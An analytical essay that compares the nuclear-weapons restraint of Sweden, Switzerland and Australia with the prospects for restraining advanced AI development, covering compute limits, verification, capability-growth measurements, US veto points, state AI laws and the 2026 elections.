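Alliances do seem to matter in their own right. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber used statistics and a case study of South Korea, and found that guarantees made protected countries significantly less likely to seek the bomb. But Britain and France were both in NATO when they tested their first weapons, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programs despite being neutral.

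### Did Sweden have a programme?

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) lists ambiguous dates first among five problems with this research. Researchers must decide when a programme began and ended, and they rarely check whether other reasonable dates would change their findings. The two main data sets treat Sweden, Switzerland and Australia very differently. Way and Weeks print both sets of dates.

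| Country | Singh and Way: exploring | Singh and Way: pursuing | Jo and Gartzke: programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1946–1969 | Never | 1946–1969 |
| Switzerland | 1946–1970 | Never | Never |
| Australia | 1956–1960 | 1961–1973 | Never |

Sweden is a full case of attempted proliferation in Jo and Gartzke's data set but not in Singh and Way's, while the reverse is true of Australia. This matters because the models count years. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Britain, France, India, Israel and Sweden spent a combined 71 years in weapons programmes. Sweden accounts for 24 of those years, but for none by Singh and Way's dates.

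Neither version fits the archives well. Jo and Gartzke say that a programme begins when a country's highest decision maker authorises it, but no Swedish prime minister ever authorised one. For countries that never declared a programme, they use the year in which nuclear activities, including uranium mills and larger reactors, noticeably increased. Sweden opened its pilot uranium plant only in 1953. The codebook gives 1946 as the start because the defence research institute was gathering resources by then, but those resources amounted to a few dozen researchers.

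Singh and Way's dates for Australia have the opposite weakness, because Menzies's 1961 request to Britain was short-lived and Australia made no steady effort to get a bomb in the next few years. Jo and Gartzke leave Australia out because it took part in a British project in the 1950s rather than running its own. That reason is fair for the 1950s but does not account for Gorton's reactor.

Another problem is that the choice of end date affects which explanation appears to fit. If the Swiss effort ended in 1964, when ministers refused the money, the Mirage affair is the obvious cause. If it ended in 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks more important. Someone who counts the secret committee could choose 1988. For Sweden, an end date of 1966 favours the budget decision as the explanation, while 1969 favours the treaty.

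The share of democracies that succeeded in getting the bomb, among those that tried, also depends on the dates. The following count leaves out the United States, South Africa (where only the white minority could vote) and Pakistan (which was under martial law when its programme began).

| What counts as trying | Democracies that tried and stopped | Share that built the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| A programme aimed at regular production | None | 4 of 4 |
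| Jo and Gartzke's "programme" | Sweden | 4 of 5 |
| Singh and Way's "pursuing" | Australia | 4 of 5 |
| Singh and Way's "exploring" or "pursuing" | Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil | 4 of 8 |
| The same, with countries from Levite's list that "tried but gave up" | Also Austria, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway | 4 of 13 |

Brazil may not belong on this list. It had elected governments when it began exploring in 1953, but the army took power in 1964. Even without Brazil, the success rate falls from 100 per cent to about a third as the definition of trying becomes looser. A writer can therefore support or dispute the claim that democracies restrain themselves by choosing the last row or the first.

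### How much the statistics can predict

In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Mark Bell tested 31 variables that earlier studies had called important. He checked whether each still mattered when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether it helped predict cases that he had not used to fit the model. Few of the variables explained much about which countries had sought the bomb, and even fewer improved the predictions.

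Studies of the treaty itself have also produced mixed results. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites a summary of 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Even a correlation would not show that the treaty reduces proliferation, because governments that have already lost interest in the bomb are more willing to sign.

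Uncertain dates can also spread from one study to another. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested a forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories, which it treated as the "truth" about each country. A model that passed this test might just reproduce doubtful classifications, including the one that has Australia pursuing nuclear weapons for 13 unbroken years.

Case studies avoid some of these problems, but there are few countries to study. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) compares France and Pakistan with Egypt and South Africa. It finds that security, domestic politics and norms all matter, but none is enough alone. Sagan's 2011 review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits both kinds of research with progress but still finds serious gaps.

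### What separated the builders from the rest

The table compares the seven democracies on four features that might explain the difference.

| Country | Outcome | Own plutonium separation plant | Sought a great power's role | Treaty with a nuclear-armed protector | Organised opposition before leaders committed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Built | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1949 | No |
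| France | Built | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1949 | Yes, but outside government |
| India | Built | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Israel | Built | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sweden | Stopped | Only experimental | No | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Stopped | No | No | No | Yes |
| Australia | Stopped | No | No | Yes, from 1951 | Yes, inside government |

The plutonium plant is the only factor that completely separates the democracies that built the bomb from those that gave it up. In Britain and Israel, leaders who wanted a bomb ordered the plant, so it was partly a result of their determination. France and India are more revealing, because each had plutonium facilities officially meant for civilian use before its leaders had clearly decided to build a weapon. Once those facilities existed, opponents had to stop a project that was already working, whereas Swedish ministers could end their program by refusing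 to pay for the next stage.

Great-power ambitions help explain why Britain and France built the bomb, since their leaders thought countries of their standing should have it, but they do not explain why Israel did. Foreign threats explain Israel's decision, and part of India's, better than they explain Britain's. All three countries that stopped had early opposition to the bomb, but so did India and France. Opposition seems to have worked only where the opponents had power over the government, as they did in Erlander's party and Gorton's cabinet. Switzerland fits this pattern less well, because its campaigners lost both votes and the Mirage affair better explains the cabinet's refusal.

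Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, and there are only seven countries. With so few cases, someone who knows the outcomes can nearly always find a feature that distinguishes the countries that built the bomb from those that didn't. The plutonium plant is the most plausible candidate because Sweden's budget refusal of 1966 is direct evidence of how lacking one mattered. But adding Japan could break the pattern, because it is a democracy that has separated large amounts of plutonium and has not built a bomb.

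## Which conditions of nuclear restraint hold for advanced AI

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia gave up their nuclear weapons programs before they had the plants to make a bomb, in circumstances that made stopping fairly easy. Almost none of those circumstances hold for a country that leads in advanced AI today. More of them hold for a country behind the leaders, but its restraint would achieve less.

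Companies train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on huge amounts of data. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer. Researchers call the amount of calculation involved "compute".

| Condition | The three countries around 1960 | A country that leads in AI | A country that follows in AI |
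|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | The state, or companies that needed its money | Private companies with their own money | Universities, public institutes and smaller companies |
| Civilian value of the disputed step | Low by the mid-1960s | Very high | High, but the country can buy much of it abroad |
| An ally as a substitute | Partly | No | Partly |
| A visible line | Separating plutonium in quantity | None that experts agree on | Same, but further from any likely line |
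| A treaty with reciprocal limits | From 1968 | None | None |

### Technologies that nobody built

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people hold back from technologies more often than we remember. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust and an early Soviet internet. In England, a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanical sawmills kept people from pursuing them for centuries. He also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered as examples.

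Maas thinks the record of arms control looks worse than it is because people remember the failures and overlook the weapons that were never built. When a state gives up a promising weapon, people tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked.

His nuclear count depends heavily on the word "considered", because a looser definition of trying adds many countries that stopped. Some of his other cases were delays. For example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s, but companies are now spending far more on the same goal.

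Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. He thinks projects were easier to stop when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. By 1965 the Swedish bomb program faced a long development path, had few institutions behind it, and was opposed by most of the public. Maas finds all these features absent or weaker in AI.

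*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four subjects: the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of the four is about countries that considered building nuclear weapons and gave up the idea.

The works Hatz reviewed often list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, it is changing very fast, private companies dominate it, outsiders have trouble checking what anyone is doing, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

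### Who builds it

The Swedish government could end its nuclear weapons plans in 1966 by not funding them in the budget, because the power companies had no use for a bomb and no one else would pay for one.

Private companies now build the most capable AI systems. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Amazon invested 100 billion dollars in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google 85 billion and Meta 72 billion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites American defence awards of up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four awards equal at most about 0.3 per cent of the 257 billion dollars that Amazon, Google and Meta invested.

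A legislature therefore cannot stop AI development by refusing to fund it. It has to restrict what companies are already doing, and they will probably resist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because the people who end up running them are those who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. Barnett is not a neutral judge of the companies, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, but their interest in resisting restrictions is clear. In Sweden, by contrast, commercial interests favored restraint, because power companies preferred reactors that were poorly suited to making a bomb.

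Private ownership does not necessarily reassure foreign rivals. When AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's success as a sign of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

### Whether the disputed step has civilian value

Reactors had obvious civilian value in 1960, but by the mid-1960s Swedish power companies could produce nuclear electricity without the extra steps a bomb required.

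The useful and dangerous parts of AI are much harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. A company that wants a better programming assistant trains a more capable general model, and the same model may also be better at breaking into computers. Every step towards a more dangerous system can therefore bring in money.

Barnett proposes that governments ban training above a certain amount of compute but let people keep using existing models. This would protect the benefits AI already provides, though not the future ones that investors are paying for. He also wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to use chips remotely in large data centres. The American offer of cheap enriched uranium worked in a similar way, but it succeeded partly because the Swedish buyers did not want weapons, whereas many buyers of AI chips want more capable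 models.

### Whether an ally's protection can replace it

Swedish officers could give up their own bomb more easily once they believed that American weapons would serve the same purpose. Whether an ally's AI can replace a country's own depends on why the country wants AI. If the country wants protection from an enemy with better AI-enabled weapons, an alliance might be enough. If it wants economic growth, it needs AI services every day, and the supplier can raise the price or cut off access.

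An ally's AI is therefore more like imported reactor fuel than a nuclear umbrella. Some countries will accept the dependence, while others will want their own system even if it is worse. *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (Ibrahim, 2025) lists technological sovereignty among the main themes of Swiss AI for 2026.

The country leading in AI has no stronger ally to rely on, and its rivals worry that it might use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure those rivals. They use "restraint" in an unusual sense, to mean that the United States could still build powerful AI but would not use it to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could.

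A government's promise not to use advanced AI to dominate its rivals can be hard to make credible. Suppose the United States made a large sacrifice now to show its good intentions. An aggressive government would gain more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful government would make, so rivals could not infer good intentions from the sacrifice.

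A penalty for breaking the promise works better in theory, but it has to exceed everything the country could gain by breaking that promise. One of the more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips abroad, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with overwhelming AI might take the chips back by force, and its government might change its mind once it had that much power.

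Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world in which rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, because a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. Rivals seem to be in that position today. But greater trust would make a rival less afraid of American AI without giving the United States any reason to stop building it.

### Whether there is a line to stop at

Sweden had trouble separating research on protection against nuclear weapons from research on building them, but the larger steps toward a bomb were easy to recognise. It was clear whether a country had a plant that could separate plutonium in quantity, and inspectors could weigh the plutonium.

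Barnett finds no clear points of no return for AI. Before developers train a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Nobody knows how to measure whether a model could produce a dangerous successor by automating AI research, either. He concludes that governments should prepare early, because a clear warning may come too late.

A limit on training compute would create an artificial line, and better methods would gradually make it useless. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep blocking the same kind of model, a limit set today would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years at the slow rate, and to 1/3,600 at the fast one. Because this range is so wide, a government could not know how quickly to lower the limit. Barnett therefore also wants restrictions on some AI research,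 which would be more intrusive and harder to check than a compute limit.

Developing a dangerous model would also be harder to reverse than developing nuclear weapons. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during training, and Barnett says that how to prove they have deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. A dangerous model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on a few, so governments would have to monitor small groups of chips as well as the largest data centres.

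### Whether a treaty offers reciprocity

West Germany's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty could partly reassure Swiss planners who worried about a West German bomb. No treaty places similar limits on the most capable AI systems.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, suggest why. They argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

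In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the AI data company Scale AI, go further and argue that voluntary pauses cannot end the competition. They consider a plan in which the major powers pause development when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as hacking. They argue that nobody would pause, because armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

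"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage its training runs or data centres. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

The Swedish case partly counters the claim about armed forces. Swedish officers wanted the bomb for years, and the country still gave it up, so military demand does not guarantee that a program will continue. But Sweden could stop without giving a rival the lead. The argument about verification is harder to answer. The early nuclear treaty had poor verification, and all three countries still complied with it, probably because by then they had little to gain from cheating. A leading AI power could have much more to gain.

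Barnett agrees that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind and that lasting restraint needs verification, but he thinks governments could build it. Few factories make advanced chips, most AI chips by performance are in large data centres, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, also thinks verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

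The two sides disagree less about voluntary pauses than about what could replace them. Hendrycks and his co-authors make a good case against a pause that nobody can check, but their case is much weaker against an agreement that inspectors can enforce. But Barnett's plan requires the American and Chinese governments to accept inspectors, which he thinks is unlikely today.

### Whether the country leads or follows

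Sweden's decision to abandon its nuclear weapons program did not alter the balance between the superpowers, but if the United States alone paused AI development, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

The cost of pausing also depends on whether a lead grows by itself. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial advantage could become much larger, because AI helps to build better AI. Some evidence of this comes from the research organisation METR, which spent about eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

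METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and called this range very uncertain. Its figures cover well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A speed-up at one company also does not mean that its lead is growing, since other companies use AI too.

Nuclear history suggests that a lead in advanced AI might not last. As Hatz reports, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project despite its heavy security, and Ord expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak as well. Neither growing leads nor leaked ideas would encourage a leader to pause alone, because pausing would give up a valuable lead in the first case and could let close rivals overtake in the second.

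### What a two-year delay would mean

Sweden lost little by postponing its decision from 1956 to 1968. It faced no attack, and a bomb finished in 1972 would have been about as useful against an invasion fleet as one finished in 1965.

AI is changing much faster. METR measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve of this form:

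Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months. At that rate, the time horizon doubles six times in two years, growing by a factor of 2^6, or 64. This factor changes a lot with the doubling time.

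| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Slow end of METR's long-run trend | About 11 times |
| 6 months | Fast end of METR's long-run trend | 16 times |
| 4 months | Recent progress on METR's earlier chart | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | Reports of METR's November 2026 update | About 100 times |

The long-run figures come from a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of the method. The fastest rate comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information. The article adds that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

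None of these rates can safely be extrapolated for long, because the results become meaningless. Over Sweden's twelve years, a four-month doubling time would turn a one-hour horizon into almost eight million years.

The measurements are also rough. In January, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, a difference equal to 14 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate. The trend across many models is more reliable than any single model's figure. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models were running out of tasks they could not do.

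*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work that needs judgement.

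Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the chart badly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly there from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. The data cover just five months at one company, but they come from real work, which METR's tasks only imitate.

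Even an accurate time horizon would not measure danger. A 64-fold increase could take a model from five-minute tasks to ones that take 5 hours 20 minutes, or from a week's work (40 hours) to about fifteen months' work. Whether either change makes the model more dangerous depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model and how well possible targets can defend themselves. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, and reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer screen than for software tasks.

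The factor of 64 also doesn't measure military advantage, which depends on what the other side has. A two-year stop by both sides wouldn't put either behind the other, but if only one stopped, its loss would depend on how quickly the other could turn better models into working weapons and train people to use them.

A country that waits can also reach a given ability more cheaply, because the compute it requires keeps falling. Sweden's bomb program benefited similarly in 1955, when results from abroad saved it money. Waiting is a small disadvantage for a country that wants a particular ability, but a large one if it wants to stay level with the leader.

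### What restraint by a follower would achieve

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia are all followers in AI, and none of them is holding back on principle. In November 2024 a Swedish government commission warned that the country was falling behind. Sweden has to apply the European Union's AI Act, but in June 2025 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for pausing it because common standards were missing. The Australian government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws. The government also announced an institute to study AI safety.

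Switzerland has gone further in building a model of its own. Two federal technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to everyone. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as follows:

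Compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

This gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for Apertus. That is below even the threshold of 10^25, above which European law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. If Switzerland stopped developing Apertus, the most capable systems elsewhere would be no less dangerous.

That could change as training takes less compute. Suppose a model needs a hundred times as much compute as Apertus did. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, then after about 4.2 years the Swiss could train an equally capable model with the compute they used for Apertus. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they could do so after about 14 months. A policy of publishing the weights would then be much riskier, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

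Barnett thinks smaller countries matter mainly because of their chips. He notes that the number of AI chips in these countries is growing rapidly, even though most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. A smaller country could keep track of its chips and open its data centres to inspectors. It would still have to give up some secrecy, but this would help the leading powers check that an agreement is being kept. A promise not to build a model it cannot afford would not help them do that.

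Followers can also press the leaders to negotiate, as Sweden did when it helped draft the nuclear treaty. Switzerland will host a global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that the government has budgeted six million francs for the summit and that its main aim is to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, supports international rules if they are "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

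In October 2026, Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports, members of all six parliamentary groups asked the government to raise its ambitions for the summit. On 13 November the government opposed an earlier motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) notes that it shared part of the aim. Six days later it was ready to accept motions that would commit it to seeking minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that these motions also call for independent evaluation and verification, and that the National Council still had to vote on them.

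The Swiss government plans to consult on binding domestic rules in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. The rules will implement a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable a model may be, and it does not cover national defence.

In the 1960s, other governments believed Sweden could build a bomb, so they valued its promise not to. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia cannot yet make a promise of comparable value on AI. But if training costs keep falling, a promise by countries behind the leaders in AI not to build or publish certain models will become more valuable, and it will probably be easier to obtain while none of them can build such models.

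## Whether domestic veto points could halt a national AI push

After 1958, political deadlock helped Swedish opponents of the bomb, because Sweden would not build one without a new agreement. Deadlock in Washington works against American opponents of advanced AI, because companies can keep training models with their own money and no federal law requires them to get approval first.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) offers a way to analyse this difference. He defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change policy, and who can therefore stop a proposal at a veto point. Tsebelis argues that existing policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when the members of each group agree more among themselves.

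The split among the Swedish Social Democrats made a bomb less likely, which may seem to contradict Tsebelis's point that internal division makes policy easier to change. Tsebelis assumes that a party or chamber decides by majority, so a divided one gives a proposer more ways to put a majority together. But Erlander needed almost all of his party's members of parliament, so even a small faction could act as a veto player.

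Tsebelis does not treat stable policy as good or bad. People will want many veto players if they like the status quo and few if they dislike it. He adds that what matters is the outcome when nobody agrees, which is not always the status quo. If nobody agrees on AI policy, the law stays the same while the models keep improving.

### The same vetoes, opposite effects

Suppose a proposal needs the approval of four bodies, and each approves it with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all four approve is

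0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The proposal fails 76 per cent of the time, whether it is to fund a state weapons programme or to halt private AI development. Failure means that nobody builds the weapon in the first case, but that AI development continues in the second.

Four veto players is about right for a contested American law, which has to get through the House of Representatives, the Senate, the president and usually the courts. The probabilities are invented, though, and real veto players influence each other. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

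| Assumption about the four bodies | Chance that the proposal takes effect |
|---|---|
| Each approves with probability 0.7, independently | 24% |
| All four always decide the same way | 70% |
| Three approve with probability 0.7 and the fourth with probability 0.1 | 3% |
| As in the first row, with a new attempt in each of five years | 75% |

The third row is probably closest to the United States in 2026, since one hostile president can outweigh three fairly friendly bodies. The last row is more encouraging for people who want a halt, because they need to win only one of several attempts. But AI companies would keep training better models during those five years.

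Once passed, a law that halted AI development would be protected from its opponents by the same veto points. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common view among political scientists that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. An American halt would be hard to repeal, which might reassure foreign governments that it would last, but it would also be hard to correct if Congress had drafted it badly.

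### Who could stop what in the United States

| Point of control | A state-funded project | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Can stop it by refusing the money | Can stop it only by passing a law |
| President | Can cancel it | Can block a halt with a veto; would probably need a new law to order one |
| States | Can do little against a federal project | Can restrict it within their borders, but companies can move |
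| Courts | Can stop an unlawful project | Can enforce a restriction or strike it down |
| Local permits and electricity connections | Can delay it | Can delay it |
| Elections | Can replace the people who fund it | Can replace the people who write the laws |

Refusing funding would be less effective than it was in Sweden, even against a government project. Patell and Guest point out that the government could buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent of it. If Congress cancelled such a contract, the company would lose a customer but could keep training the model.

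Several bills would let the government stop private AI training. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

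The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse the default by stopping development unless the government acted. The FRONTIER Act would leave development legal but reduce the number of people who had to agree to a halt. Congress would vote once, in advance, and a single official could then act in an emergency. But that official serves the president, so the power would be of little use under a president who opposed using it.

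The FRONTIER Act would also apply to very few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, about 16 times the compute used to train Switzerland's Apertus.

### The fight over state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Here the default favoured regulation, because states could regulate AI unless Congress stopped them. Senators protected the states' right to pass laws, but this was not a vote to slow AI down, since most state AI laws do not limit how capable a model can be. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* cites Brookings Institution research that found most state AI bills in 2025 were about protections such as restricting deepfakes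 and telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.

President Trump then tried to do by executive action what Congress had refused to do. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force could not by itself displace any state law.

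Pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The state had passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change what its Grok model says. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker law to replace the 2024 one. Colorado politicians may have wanted changes anyway, so the lawsuit was not necessarily the cause.

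Minnesota did not back down when xAI challenged its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. These two cases concern how people use AI, and a law that stopped companies from training models would probably be much harder to defend in court.

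Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026. Audits can reveal dangers, but requiring them does not by itself mean that developers need the state's approval to continue training. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reporting and openness about risks. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws stronger than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

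Some Republicans also defend state regulation. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks most likely to justify a halt.

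The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it adds no veto player, and a company still does not need anyone's permission to train a more dangerous model.

The government may have more informal influence than its published rules suggest. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most capable models. If the group's allegation is correct, officials may already be able to delay a model's release, but the public could not judge how they use that power.

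### Why local permits mostly delay

When Trump signed his order on state AI laws, he said that if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, "all you need is one hostile actor" to stop them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

That would be true if a company needed every state to agree. For a data centre, it needs only one suitable site. If four states each approve a data centre with probability 0.7, independently, the chance that at least one approves is

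1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.99

The company has a 99 per cent chance of finding a site under the same four probabilities that gave a national proposal a 24 per cent chance of success. A single town or state can therefore refuse a data centre without stopping the company from training its model elsewhere. Local opposition limits AI development nationally only if it spreads to nearly every place with enough land and electricity.

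Restrictions on data centres have spread quite far. In August 2026, Texas, a major site of data-centre construction, paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful ballot measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. The institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, but its warning that companies will build elsewhere is reasonable. It cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

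These restrictions could still slow the growth of AI, since a company that has to move a project may lose months or years. But they mostly affect new capacity, so companies can keep training models in the data centres they already have. Politicians can also answer local complaints without limiting AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. If the bill passes, some people will have less reason to oppose data centres.

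### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

These majorities are large but not large enough to halt AI development over the objection of President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes to override.

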